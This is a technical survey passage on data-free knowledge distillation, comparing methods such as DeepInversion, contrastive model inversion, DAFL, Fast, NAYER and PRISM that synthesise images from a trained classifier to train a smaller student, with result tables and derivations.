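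The batch's mix of classes also matters. The stored values describe the whole training set, so a batch of only cats would have to match an average taken over cats, ships and trucks, and the class loss would conflict with the statistics. A large batch containing every class avoids most of this conflict, but ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so even the batch of 1,216 that Yin and colleagues used has only about one image per class.

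### How much each term adds

Yin and colleagues measured each term's contribution on CIFAR-10 by training students from scratch on the resulting images. They optimised batches of 256 images for 2,000 steps using Adam with a step size of 0.05. Adam is a form of gradient descent that divides a running average of each pixel's gradient by the gradient's typical recent size, so pixels with consistently small gradients move about as fast as the rest.

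| Teacher and student | Class loss only | With image penalties | With stored statistics | Teacher's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 to ResNet-18 | 13.61% | 29.98% | 91.43% | 95.42% |
| VGG-11 to VGG-11 | 13.55% | 36.59% | 84.16% | 92.34% |
| VGG-11 to ResNet-18 | 13.45% | 39.67% | 83.82% | 92.34% |

Images made with the class loss alone teach the student almost nothing. The teacher classifies them as intended, but the student's accuracy stays close to the 10% expected from guessing. Adding the image penalties helps somewhat. Matching the stored statistics as well raises accuracy by a further 61 percentage points with the ResNet teacher and by more than 44 with the VGG teachers. Another term, which favours images on which teacher and student disagree, brings the ResNet student to 93.26%.

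These accuracies are slightly optimistic, because Yin and colleagues chose the penalty weights by a grid search on student accuracy. Measuring that accuracy takes real labelled images, which someone doing data-free distillation may not have. The best weight for the statistics varied between 1 and 100 across their experiments, so it can't safely be copied from one teacher to another. When He and colleagues reran DeepInversion in 2026 with a similar ResNet-34 teacher, the student reached 89.69%, against 95.20% for the same student trained on the real data, which is close enough to confirm the main result.

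The images also became less specific to the teacher. When Yin and colleagues repeated the test with other ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-18 recognised 94.4% of the images DeepInversion made from ResNet-50, up from 28.0%, and VGG-11 recognised 80.1%, up from 6.7%. Many objects also had suitable surroundings, such as water around a catamaran. The target label doesn't specify water, so the teacher had evidently learned the association from photographs of catamarans.

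The statistics do not have to be very exact. In another test with a VGG-11 teacher, Yin and colleagues replaced the stored values with means and variances computed from a few real training images.

| Source of the statistics | Student accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 real image | 61.78% |
| 10 real images | 80.94% |
| 100 real images | 83.64% |
| 1,000 real images | 84.53% |
| Batch normalisation layers | 84.44% |

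Statistics from a hundred images work nearly as well as averages over the entire training set. Even those from a single photograph, which can show only one of the ten classes, give far better results than the image penalties alone. Much of the information in the statistics must therefore be common to all the classes, at least in this network. An owner willing to release a few images, or just their statistics, can also make up for missing batch normalisation layers.

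### The cost on ImageNet

Larger images need many more steps. On ImageNet, Yin and colleagues ran 20,000 steps for each batch of 1,216 images, which took two hours on eight V100 GPUs. Making 215,000 images from a ResNet-50 took 2,800 GPU-hours, or about 47 seconds per image. (Li and colleagues report 28,000 GPU-hours, which is ten times too high.) The time grows in proportion to the number of images because each batch starts from noise and reuses nothing from earlier ones.

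Optimising at low resolution first cuts the GPU time to about a tenth. The search runs for 2,000 steps on images 112 pixels square, enlarges them to 224 pixels by repeating each pixel, then runs for another 1,000 steps to fill in detail. One V100 produces 84 images in six minutes this way, or one every 4.3 seconds, so the full set of 215,000 takes about 260 GPU-hours.

Most of the saving comes from running fewer steps rather than from using smaller images. Even with every step at full size, 3,000 steps would make the search almost seven times shorter than the original 20,000. A step at 112 pixels processes a quarter as many pixels as a step at 224, so the 2,000 early steps take about as much computation as 500 full-size ones, which roughly halves what is left. The main benefit of the lower resolution may be that the rough layout of an image settles in fewer steps when there are fewer pixels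 to coordinate.

Adapting the method takes some trial and error with the loss weights. For a later experiment that added new classes to an existing classifier, Yin and colleagues chose the weights so that all the loss terms had about the same magnitude, then adjusted them by looking at the generated images. This is a reasonable starting point for a new teacher and needs no real data.

### Why the statistics help

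Means and variances seem a crude description of a photograph collection, so it is not obvious why matching them should add 61 points. To investigate, He and colleagues used a ResNet-34 teacher, which has 16 blocks, each with two batch normalisation layers on its main path. In each run, they applied the statistics penalty to only one block, made a set of images and trained a student on them. They compared these students with one trained on images made without matching any statistics and one trained on images that matched all 36 layers.

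Matching an early block's statistics hardly improved accuracy over using none. Accuracy rose steadily with the depth of the matched block, and matching only the deepest block did almost as well as matching all blocks. The pattern was the same for a vision transformer and a ConvNeXt, for which He and colleagues had to compute the target statistics from real images. It held on both CIFAR-10 and a set of 100 ImageNet classes.

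The test may not fully apply to DeepInversion because He and colleagues ran it with contrastive model inversion, which trains a generator and has its own way of keeping images varied. DeepInversion searches directly over pixels, with no generator to keep its images smooth, so it may depend more on the early layers. The test also measured how well the images train a student, not how natural they look to people.

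Early layers respond to colours, edges and textures that every class shares, while late layers respond to combinations that separate the classes. He and colleagues checked this by computing each channel's mean and standard deviation for individual real images. Images of different classes were thoroughly mixed in early blocks but formed a separate cluster for each class in the deepest blocks.

They also give a mathematical reason why early statistics are weak. Per-channel statistics record how often each feature occurs, but not which features occur together. Suppose an image has only two positions. In a real image, channels A and B both have activations 1, 0, so both features appear at the first position. In a false image, A has 1, 0 and B has 0, 1. Each channel has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25 in both images, so the penalty is the same. A unit in the next layer that computes $\text{ReLU}(A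 + B - 1.5)$ gives 0.5 at the first position of the real image and zero everywhere in the false one, so that layer's statistics differ. He and colleagues extend this idea into a complete artificial teacher, for which some images match the first layer's statistics perfectly and have a lower class loss than real data. The simplest student that copies the teacher on those images performs at chance on real ones, because it has learned to rely on a texture that real images never contain.

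At the deepest layer, the statistics and the class loss restrict the images far more together than separately. If the last layer receives 512 values and has ten classes, as in a ten-class ResNet-34, the values can change in at least 503 independent directions without affecting any class probability. With the class loss alone, a synthetic image could be badly wrong in all of them. The statistics prevent this by limiting the total variance, which leaves very little for these directions.

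The argument is short in an idealised case. Late in training, a good classifier tends to map all images of a class to nearly the same point, which lies in line with that class's template in the final layer. Researchers call this neural collapse. Measure all points from the overall mean, let $c_y$ be the point for class $y$, and let $V$ be the average of $\|c_y\|^2$ over the classes. Since the real images sit at these points, $V$ is also their total variance. For synthetic images with final values $z$ and equally frequent target classes, expanding the square gives

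$$\mathbb{E}\|z - c_y\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\|z\|^2 + V - 2\,\mathbb{E}[z \cdot c_y]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the synthetic images. Matching the means and variances ensures that $\mathbb{E}\|z\|^2$ is at most $V$. If the classes are also symmetrically arranged, a class loss as low as that of the real data requires $\mathbb{E}[z \cdot c_y]$ to be at least $V$. The right-hand side is then at most $V + V - 2V = 0$. A squared distance can't be negative, so every synthetic image must land exactly on its class's point, including in the 503 directions that the class loss ignores.

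Real teachers only approximate this, and He and colleagues prove a looser bound for them. The result concerns the teacher's final representation and doesn't determine the pixels, since different images can produce the same representation. It explains how so few numbers can guide the search so well. It also suggests that a teacher without batch normalisation lacks information about its deep layers in particular, which another source might provide.

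### A parallel method from the same year

Haroush, Hubara and colleagues (2019), in *The Knowledge Within*, arrived at the same idea independently. They wanted to store a network's numbers with fewer bits, which usually requires some training data to repair the lost accuracy. They first tried Gaussian noise with the mean and variance of the real pixels, and images that maximise one class's logit. Neither method constrained the activations inside the network, and they suspected that the statistics of those activations differed from those of real data. Their measurements confirmed this, so they began optimising images to match the real-data statistics directly.

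Their penalty treats each channel as a normal distribution and computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the stored distribution and that of the synthetic batch:

$$\log \frac{\sigma}{\bar{\sigma}} + \frac{\bar{\sigma}^2 + (\mu - \bar{\mu})^2}{2\sigma^2} - \frac{1}{2}$$

For the worked channel above, this penalty is 0.208 before the step and 0.184 after it. It falls much less than DeepInversion's did because it depends on the gap between the means relative to the spread of the synthetic activations, and the step reduced that spread faster than the gap.

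The scaling can make a large difference. Suppose a channel's mean is too high by 1 and its variance is already right. DeepInversion's penalty for this channel on its own is 1 whatever the variance, while the divergence is 0.005 if the variance is 100 and 50 if the variance is 0.01. The divergence therefore gives more weight to low-variance channels, but it can become very large for channels that hardly vary. Haroush and colleagues add a small constant to the measured variance to handle channels that do not vary at all, and they note that a squared error on the means and variances would also work.

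Other parts of their method differ too. The class term is $e^{-z_y/\text{scale}}$, where $z_y$ is the target logit, so its influence fades as the logit grows, which keeps the search from pushing the output to extremes. The smoothness prior is the mean squared difference between the image and a blurred copy of it. At each step, they make several copies of each image with random crops, flips and blanked-out patches, and combine the gradients from all of them, instead of shifting the image once. They also found that matching the statistics alone can produce images, without any target classes. Adding the class term improved the results in some cases but added weights to tune, and the class-only version of the search was very sensitive to its settings.

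### Combining several teachers

Images made from a single teacher still reflect characteristics specific to that teacher. Li and colleagues measured this by making images from ResNet-50 and from MobileNetV2, a small network designed for phones, and computing the statistics penalty for each set of images in both networks.

| Images | Penalty in ResNet-50 | Penalty in MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| Real ImageNet photographs | 0.018 | 0.722 |
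| Made from ResNet-50 | 0.049 | 4.927 |
| Made from MobileNetV2 | 0.144 | 1.498 |

Real photographs have the lowest penalty in both networks. The images optimised against ResNet-50 come fairly close in that network, but in MobileNetV2 their penalty is almost seven times that of real photographs.

MixMix therefore averages the losses over several teachers $f_1, \dots, f_m$ that classify the same things:

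$$\min_{\hat{x}} \; \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \Big( \lambda_1 \, \ell(f_i(\hat{x}), y) + \lambda_2 \, R_{\text{feature}}(\hat{x}; f_i) \Big) + R_{\text{prior}}(\hat{x})$$

A pattern that works only because of a quirk in one network is unlikely to work for others, so images optimised against several teachers have to contain features that the teachers share. Li and colleagues collected 21 ImageNet classifiers from many design families. They used three chosen at random for each batch, because memory and computation grow with the number of teachers.

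They also mix the images themselves during the search, shrinking one image, pasting it into a rectangle in another, and setting the target to a blend of the two classes weighted by area. If the rectangle covers a quarter of the picture, the pasted image's class gets a quarter of the weight. The teacher must then be able to recognise each image's class even when the image is shrunk or partly covered, which rules out many of the meaningless solutions. With this mixing, even a search without stored statistics produced some basic shapes and textures.

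The 21 classifiers averaged 96.95% accuracy on the MixMix images and 85.96% on DeepInversion images from a ResNet-50, and their accuracy varied much less on the MixMix images. The comparison is biased towards MixMix because its images were optimised using losses from the same classifiers. However, each batch used only three of them, so most of the classifiers were not used to make any given image.

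The images take longer to make, about two hours for 1,024 on eight consumer graphics cards, but they can be used to train many different students and do not have to be remade for each new teacher. The approach depends on having several networks trained for the same task. Dozens are available to download for ImageNet, but someone given a company's private classifier usually has only that one network.

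## Making the synthetic images varied and cheap

DeepInversion starts every batch from fresh noise and never compares it with earlier batches. The images therefore tend to resemble one another, and later batches take as long to produce as the first. Later methods address both problems, mostly by replacing the search over pixels with a generator.

### Mode collapse

Mode collapse occurs when synthetic images are nearly all alike. Many different images would satisfy the class loss and the statistics penalty, but gradient descent tends to reach similar ones. Matching the stored variances requires some spread within a batch, but nothing stops the next batch from repeating the same images. Fang, Song and colleagues (2021) point out in *Contrastive Model Inversion for Data-Free Knowledge Distillation* that the frogs DeepInversion makes from a ResNet-34 have much the same colour and background.

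Repetitive images harm a student because distillation constrains its outputs only on the images it receives. For example, if a teacher computes $z = 2x_1 + 3x_2$ and the synthetic two-pixel images are (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), the teacher's outputs are 5, 10 and 15. A student with weights (2.5, 2.5) reproduces all three exactly, and so does one with weights (5, 0). More images along the same line wouldn't distinguish either student from the teacher. But on the image (1, −1), the teacher gives −1 while the students give 0 and 5. Adding one image off the line, such as (1, 0), would determine both weights.

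Kim and colleagues measured the problem on CIFAR-10 with two scores, precision (how far the synthetic images stay within the range of real ones) and recall (how much of that range they cover). DeepInversion's images had a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 0.003, while those from a generator trained on the real photographs had 0.70 and 0.44. The harm to a student is probably smaller than the recall score suggests, given how well DeepInversion's images trained a ResNet-18.

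### Rewarding disagreement with the student

Yin and colleagues proposed a remedy of their own, Adaptive DeepInversion, which brings the partly trained student into the search. It adds a term that is low when teacher and student disagree about an image:

$$R_{\text{compete}}(\hat{x}) = 1 - \mathrm{JS}(p_T, p_S), \qquad \mathrm{JS}(p_T, p_S) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p_T, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p_S, M)$$

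Here $M$ is the average of the two sets of probabilities. Suppose the teacher gives an image 0.9 for cat and 0.1 for dog. If the student agrees, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, JS, is zero and the term equals 1. If the student gives 0.5 to each, the term falls to 0.90, and if it gives 0.1 for cat and 0.9 for dog, the term falls to 0.63. The divergence can't exceed log 2, about 0.69, so one extreme image cannot dominate the batch. The class loss still applies, so the search favours images that the teacher recognises and the student gets wrong.

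The method then alternates between synthesis and distillation, adding one new batch of images to the existing set after every 50 distillation steps. On CIFAR-10, this raised the accuracy of the ResNet-34 teacher's student from 91.43% to 93.26%. The VGG-11 teacher's two students each gained more than six points, reaching 90.78% and 90.36%. The drawback is that the new images target one student's mistakes, whereas a plain DeepInversion set can be used to train any number of students.

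### Diversity as an objective

Rewarding disagreement encourages variety only indirectly, and some images cause disagreement only because they are outliers. Fang and colleagues' contrastive model inversion (CMI) directly penalises similarity between images.

The obvious measure would be the distance between two images in the teacher's feature space. But the teacher never learned to judge similarity there, and because the distance has no upper limit, maximising it may simply produce abnormal images. CMI instead trains a small extra network that turns the teacher's features for image $i$ into a vector $v_i$. It compares vectors by the cosine of the angle between them, written $\text{sim}$, and minimises

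$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cr}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_i \left[ \log \frac{\exp\big(\text{sim}(v_i, v_i^+)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j} \exp\big(\text{sim}(v_i, v_j^-)/\tau\big)} \right]$$

The vector $v_i^+$ comes from another view of the same image, such as a crop, and the vectors $v_j^-$ come from other images. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.5 and an image has a similarity of 0.9 to its own crop. If there are two other images and each has a similarity of 0.8 to the first, the loss is 0.49. If each has a similarity of 0.1, the loss is −0.91. An image therefore has a lower loss when it is easier to tell apart from the others.

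The full procedure makes one batch at a time:

1. Initialise a new generator and a set of random input vectors.
2. Generate a batch, and draw some earlier images from a memory bank.
3. Compute the contrastive loss on all these images, and the usual inversion loss on the new ones.
4. Update the input vectors, the generator and the comparison network together, and repeat from step 2.
5. After a set number of updates, add the batch to the bank and discard the generator.

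A generator suits this search because it produces all its pixels from shared weights, which keeps neighbouring pixels consistent. Because it is discarded after one batch, no single generator has to cover the whole dataset. Kim and colleagues also use a new generator for each batch, because when they kept training one generator on changing random vectors, its images depended little on those vectors. Their images had a recall of 0.28 on CIFAR-10, about a hundred times DeepInversion's, although their method also adds features from the teacher to the images.

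CMI keeps a disagreement term but switches it off wherever teacher and student choose different classes. The term therefore rewards only differences in confidence, which moves images towards the boundary between classes instead of towards outliers. The results below show the effect of removing each part of CMI in turn, using a small wide ResNet (WRN-16-1) as the student and WRN-40-2 as the teacher.

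| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 90.01% | 57.91% |
| Without the contrastive loss | 85.97% | 56.41% |
| Without the generator (pixel search) | 83.65% | 54.15% |
| Without the disagreement term | 87.71% | 56.88% |

The contrastive loss raises accuracy by four points on CIFAR-10 and one and a half on CIFAR-100. Removing the generator lowers accuracy by even more, but the comparison is not quite fair to pixel search because CMI passes the contrastive gradient only through the crop. Without a generator's shared weights, that gradient doesn't change the pixels outside the crop.

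More variety does not always help. Exchanging features between images while generating them makes them more varied, but *Close Shortcut Wins Long* (2026) finds that it also blurs the boundaries between classes and lowers accuracy.

### One generator for the whole dataset

Training a single generator and keeping it is much cheaper. Once trained, it makes an image from a random vector in one forward pass. A generative adversarial network (GAN) normally trains its generator against a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. That requires real images, so in DAFL (data-free learning) Chen and colleagues use the fixed teacher in the discriminator's place. The teacher can't tell real from fake, but it can classify, and they built three losses from its outputs on a batch of $n$ images:

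$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{oh}} = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_i \log p_{t_i}(x_i), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{a}} = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_i \|h(x_i)\|_1, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{ie}} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \bar{p}_k \log \bar{p}_k$$

The one-hot loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{oh}}$, is low when the teacher assigns high probability to $t_i$, the class it ranks highest. The activation loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{a}}$, favours strong features $h$ just before the final layer, on the theory that real images activate the teacher's filters more than noise does. The information entropy loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ie}}$, uses the teacher's probabilities averaged over the batch and is lowest when that average is equal across all $K$ classes. The generator minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{oh}} + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{a}} + \beta \mathcal{L}_{\text{ie}}$, with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 5$.

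With two classes, for example, a batch in which every image has probabilities (0.99, 0.01) has the same one-hot loss as a batch split evenly between (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99). Only the entropy of the average prediction distinguishes them, at 0.06 for the first batch and 0.69 for the second. Chen and colleagues' test on MNIST shows how much this matters.

| Losses used to train the generator | Student accuracy |
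|---|---|
| None (untrained generator) | 88.01% |
| Activation | 15.95% |
| One-hot | 78.77% |
| Information entropy | 88.14% |
| One-hot and activation | 42.07% |
| Activation and information entropy | 95.53% |
| One-hot and information entropy | 97.25% |
| All three | 98.20% |

Without the entropy loss, the trained generators do worse than an untrained one because they produce too few images of some digits. The case for the activation loss is weaker. *Robustness and Diversity Seeking Data-Free Knowledge Distillation* (2020) computed this loss for well-trained teachers, got −7.96 on MNIST but only −0.17 on CIFAR-10, and left it out. That paper also found that DAFL is sensitive to $\beta$ and that training did not converge with $\beta = 500$.

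DAFL's student reached 92.22% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 74.47% on CIFAR-100, compared with 95.58% and 77.84% for its ResNet-34 teachers. However, the entropy loss balances only the classes, so a generator that produced just one convincing image per class would still minimize it.

### Generators that look for disagreement

Adversarial generators avoid that solution, because an image loses its value once the student has learned it. Micaelli and Storkey's method and *Data-Free Adversarial Distillation* both train the generator $G$ to increase the discrepancy $D$ between teacher and student, and the student to reduce it:

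$$\min_{S} \max_{G} \; \mathbb{E}_{z} \Big[ D\big(T(G(z)),\, S(G(z))\big) \Big]$$

Neither needs stored statistics. *Data-Free Adversarial Distillation* justifies the approach by noting that nobody can average the discrepancy over every possible image. If the generator supplies hard images, the discrepancy on them is an upper bound on the true average, so reducing it should be enough. The argument depends on the generator finding those hard images, which a collapsed generator does not do.

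The methods differ in their choice of $D$. Micaelli and Storkey use the KL divergence, and also train the student to match the teacher's attention maps, which record where in the image its features are strong. When the two networks nearly agree, the KL divergence is roughly proportional to the square of the gap between them, so its gradient shrinks with the gap. The gradient of the mean absolute error stays the same size however small the gap is. *Learning to Retain while Acquiring* (2023) gives this as the reason *Data-Free Adversarial Distillation* uses absolute error.

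When the generator is trained to target the student's current mistakes, it moves on to new images, and the student can forget what it learned from old ones. Remedies include storing earlier images and keeping a second generator whose weights are a moving average of the first one's.

A single generator also has limited capacity. *Large-Scale Generative Data-Free Distillation* (2020) reports that a student on CIFAR-100 reached 76.42% accuracy with one generator and 77.02% with an ensemble. For ImageNet, it used a separate generator for each of the 1,000 classes.

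### Reusing shared features

Fang, Mo and colleagues (2021), in *Up to 100× Faster Data-free Knowledge Distillation*, found a compromise between a new generator for every batch and one generator for everything. Images from one dataset share features, such as fur in a set of animals, and it is wasteful to rediscover fur in every batch. Their method, Fast, keeps a set of shared generator weights $\hat{\theta}$ and adapts a copy of them to each batch. Starting from $\theta = \hat{\theta}$, it takes $k$ steps on DeepInversion's loss $\mathcal{L}$, including a disagreement term:

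$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha \nabla_{\theta}\, \mathcal{L}\big(G(z; \theta)\big)$$

The input vector $z$ changes in the same way. The adapted generator produces the batch, and the shared weights then move part of the way towards the adapted ones:

$$\hat{\theta} \leftarrow \hat{\theta} + \eta\, (\theta - \hat{\theta})$$

Changes that help with many batches accumulate in $\hat{\theta}$, while changes that suit only one batch tend to cancel out. After a while, a good batch takes only a few steps, whereas DeepInversion takes 2,000. The method periodically replaces the shared input vector with a new random one to keep the images varied.

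Fast also changes the target for the statistics. It keeps a running average $\mu_a$ of the means of the images already made, and compares the stored mean with $(1 - m)\mu_a + m\,\mu(\hat{x})$ instead of with $\mu(\hat{x})$ alone. Suppose a channel's stored mean is 1, the running average is 0.8, and $m$ is 0.5. The new batch then needs a mean of 1.2 for the combined value to match the stored mean. The variances work the same way. Successive batches therefore have different targets, and they have to resemble the training data only when taken together.

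Fang and colleagues tested these ideas with five steps per batch, on a small wide ResNet student.

| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels, each batch from scratch | 44.74% | 3.11% |
| Generator, each batch from scratch | 87.33% | 35.48% |
| Generator, continuing from the last batch | 90.91% | 59.38% |
| Generator, shared weights | 91.79% | 61.43% |
| Shared weights and running statistics | 91.96% | 63.83% |

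Most of the benefit comes from using a generator and not restarting it for each batch. Continuing from the last batch comes within about two points of using the shared weights.

For a ResNet-34 teacher on CIFAR-10, DeepInversion took 42.1 GPU-hours to make 50,000 images. Fast, with ten steps per batch, took 0.28, which is 150 times less. On ImageNet, Fast made 140,000 images in 6.28 hours, 26 times less than the 166 hours for DeepInversion. The thousand separate generators took about 300 hours. With a ResNet-50 as both teacher and student, the student's accuracy was 68.61% with Fast, 68.00% with DeepInversion and 69.75% with the separate generators.

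These times exclude student training. When He and colleagues timed the whole process on a vision transformer, Fast took 5.97 hours and DeepInversion took 36.87, so Fast was about six times faster overall.

### Class names as the generator's input

*NAYER* (2023) gives the generator a more informative input than random numbers. A pretrained language model turns a phrase containing the class name into a vector $e_y$, and the generator turns that vector into an image. These vectors already reflect some of the relations between classes, so the vector for "a class of a dog" is closer to the one for a cat than to the one for a car.

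The difficulty is that $e_y$ never changes for a given class, so a fixed generator would return the same image every time. NAYER therefore moves the randomness from the input into a layer $N$ with random initial weights:

$$\hat{x} = G\big(N(e_y)\big)$$

Different versions of the layer produce different images, and one layer can also be used for several images at once. The rest of the objective is standard and includes the statistics penalty if the teacher has batch normalisation.

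NAYER's advantage grows as the task becomes harder. On CIFAR-100, with WRN-40-2 as teacher and WRN-16-1 as student, it reached 62.23% accuracy, against 57.91% for CMI and 54.02% for Fast. These methods differ in more than their use of class names, but He et al. isolated the effect of the names in their own generator, using a vision transformer and CIFAR-10. Replacing random noise with class-name vectors raised the student's accuracy from 82.45% to 87.56%.

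### Starting from a pretrained image generator

All these generators are trained from scratch, whereas a diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion has already been trained to make images by removing noise step by step, guided by a written prompt. The simplest way to use one for distillation is to prompt it with "a photo of a" followed by the class name, then label the results with the teacher. *PRISM* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) identifies two weaknesses in this method: the images may differ from the teacher's training data, and a single prompt gives little variety. The prompt can also be ambiguous. For example, an earlier diffusion method generated butterflies for the ImageNet class "papillon", which is a toy spaniel.

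PRISM adds a definition or a broader category to each class name, then has a language model write many scenes and styles for it. Combining $N_c$ scenes with $N_s$ styles gives $N_c \times N_s$ prompts per class. During part of the denoising, the teacher also steers the image. If $z_t$ is the diffusion model's compressed image at step $t$, and $s$ is its ordinary denoising step, then

$$z_{t-1} = s(z_t) - \rho_t \nabla_{z_t} \mathcal{L}_{\text{BN}} - \gamma_t \nabla_{z_t} \mathcal{L}_{E}$$

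The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BN}}$ is DeepInversion's statistics penalty. The other term multiplies the teacher's score for the target class by an energy, $E = -\alpha \log \sum_i e^{z_i/\alpha}$, computed from the teacher's logits $z_i$. Energy tends to be lower for images like the training data, because the teacher gives them higher logits. Applying this guidance early, while the image was still mostly noise, caused artefacts and mode collapse.

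With a ResNet-34 teacher, a ResNet-18 student and 140,000 synthetic images, the results on the full ImageNet were as follows.

| Source of the images | Student accuracy |
|---|---|
| CMI | 37.2% |
| NAYER | 38.6% |
| Fast | 39.5% |
| PRISM | 65.1% |
| Real ImageNet photographs | 69.7% |

On a subset of ten easily distinguished classes, students trained with any of the four methods came within 2.5 points of the student trained on real data, so the diffusion model matters mainly when there are many classes. On a 100-class subset, the diffusion model reached 77.9% on its own and 83.5% with PRISM's additions. NAYER's images there had higher precision than PRISM's (96.7 against 81.6, out of 100) but lower recall (51.2 against 66.0), as one would expect if inversion makes recognisable but repetitive images.

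The gain depends on a great deal of outside data. Stable Diffusion learned from a huge number of captioned pictures from the web, possibly including some of ImageNet's own photographs. On ImageNet-R, a test set of paintings, cartoons and other renditions, the PRISM student scored 21.2% and the one trained on ImageNet scored 20.4%. The prompts specified oil paintings and cartoons, so the student probably got some of its ability to recognize renditions from the diffusion model rather than the teacher.

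He and colleagues suggest a reasonable rule that data-free distillation may use an auxiliary network only if that network can't produce images of the target classes by itself. This allows a text encoder but excludes a diffusion model. It also allows their own method, which uses a text encoder trained on images and captions. But when they replaced it with an encoder trained only on language, accuracy on CIFAR-100 was practically unchanged, at 70.44% compared with 70.41%.

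### Choosing a method

The most common benchmark pairs a ResNet-34 teacher with a ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-10. The table also includes a harder case, a WRN-40-2 teacher with a WRN-16-1 student on CIFAR-100. The accuracies come from He and colleagues. The times come from the experiments on Fast and cover only image synthesis for the ResNet pair on a single GPU.

| Method | ResNet pair, CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet pair, CIFAR-100 | GPU-hours |
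|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInversion | 89.69% | 53.77% | 42.1 |
| DAFL | 92.22% | 20.88% | 2.73 |
| Micaelli and Storkey | 93.32% | 36.60% | 1.67 |
| Fast, ten steps | 94.05% | 54.02% | 0.28 |
| CMI | 94.84% | 57.91% | 19.0 |
| NAYER | 95.21% | 62.23% | not reported |
| Student trained on real data | 95.20% | 65.31% | none |

He and colleagues say they reran DeepInversion, Fast, CMI and NAYER with the official code. But their appendix attributes the same figures for the ResNet pair to the original papers, and those for Fast and CMI match the originals to the last digit, so the figures are probably quoted from those papers. The 89.69% for DeepInversion matches neither of Yin and colleagues' own results, so it is not a reliable independent check on them.

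The ResNet pair no longer separates the best methods, and NAYER's lead over real data is one test image in 10,000. Results on harder tasks vary more, but they depend heavily on who runs the experiment. For Micaelli and Storkey's method on CIFAR-100, with WRN-40-2 as teacher and WRN-16-2 as student, the CMI paper reports 28.44% and the Fast paper 54.59%, although the two papers have the same lead author. On 100 ImageNet classes, Fast scores almost three points higher than NAYER in the PRISM paper but almost nine points lower in He and colleagues' later comparison. Differences of a few points between papers are therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

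Pixel search makes sense for a small number of images. DeepInversion's 42.1 hours come to about three seconds per image, so it could make about 3,200 CIFAR images in the time DAFL takes to train its generator. Pixel search also needs no student and no generator design. For the tens of thousands of images that distillation usually requires, a generator is much faster. Cutting the number of pixel steps is not a good alternative, because with ten steps per batch on CIFAR-100, DeepInversion's student reached 6.77% accuracy, compared with 54.02% for Fast's.

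The size of the teacher affects which generator to use. Methods that rely on one generator and no stored statistics do very badly on CIFAR-100 when the teacher is WRN-40-2, which has about a tenth of ResNet-34's parameters. Fast is a good first attempt with any batch-normalised teacher because a failed run takes only minutes. NAYER is the natural next step if the classes have names. Otherwise, CMI may be worth the extra hours it takes. For a thousand classes of ordinary objects, a diffusion model gives much better results, if outside data is acceptable. It is less likely to help with classes that were rare in its own training data, such as defects in a company's machine parts.

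Distilling on loosely related photographs is also worth trying when they are available. Chen and colleagues reached 90.65% accuracy on CIFAR-10 using CIFAR-100's photographs without their labels, but only 28.29% using MNIST's digits. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 student reached 55.74% with 1.8 million pictures of places, well below the 68.61% from Fast's 140,000 synthetic images.

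## Training the student and other uses of the images

Training the student on the synthetic images is mostly ordinary distillation. The student starts from random weights and learns to match the class probabilities that the teacher assigns to each image. The class that each image was generated to represent is no longer used. For example, if an image was generated to represent a cat and the teacher gives the finished image 0.9 for cat and 0.08 for dog, the student's target is those probabilities, not the label "cat".

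### A recipe for the student

The search pushed the teacher towards near certainty about every image, so at temperature 1 its soft outputs may contain little more than a label. If an image's logits are 12, 4 and 2, for example, the top class has a probability of 0.9996 at temperature 1, 0.905 at temperature 3 and 0.44 at temperature 20. Yin and colleagues used a temperature of 3 on ImageNet. Frank and Davis (2024), in *What Makes a Good Dataset for Knowledge Distillation?*, distilled teachers on many kinds of substitute images and found that a temperature of 2 worked best with general photograph collections and 20 with specialised photographs and computer-generated patterns.

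Augmentation, which alters images at random during training, can be much stronger in distillation than in ordinary training, where a distorted cat must still look like a cat for its label to stay correct. The teacher labels each image after the distortion, so any distortion is allowed. For computer-generated images, Frank and Davis raised the number of random distortions per image from two to four and added elastic warping and inversion. Too much augmentation made real photographs less useful, but it did less harm to synthetic images. But the teacher has to process every altered image, so its outputs can't simply be stored once and reused.

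Mixup blends two images pixel by pixel:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_1 + (1 - \lambda) x_2$$

Standard mixup blends two images and their labels in the same proportions. Haroush and colleagues instead gave the student the teacher's output for the blended image. They tested this on CIFAR-10 while repairing a compressed ResNet-44. Mixing helped most when there were few images, raising accuracy from 76.32% to 82.49% with the smallest dataset but only from 85.41% to 87.84% with one 2,000 times larger.

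| Setting | Yin and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Yin and colleagues, ImageNet | Frank and Davis, computer-generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | added during training | 140,000 | 50,000 |
| Epochs | 250 | 90 or 250 | 400 |
| Batch size | 256 | 1,024 | 256 |
| Starting learning rate | 0.1 | 1.024 | 0.1 |
| Temperature | not reported | 3 | 20 |
| Mixup | not reported | in the 250-epoch run | yes |

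In the CIFAR-10 runs, an epoch meant 195 updates rather than the usual one pass through the training set, which kept growing. One pass through CIFAR-10 itself would take about as many updates.

Yin and colleagues generated new images throughout those runs. With a VGG-11 teacher, they generated a batch of 256 images four times per epoch, trained the student on it immediately, and then trained on images drawn at random from all the earlier batches. This produced about 256,000 images over the run. With a ResNet-34 teacher, they generated images half as often.

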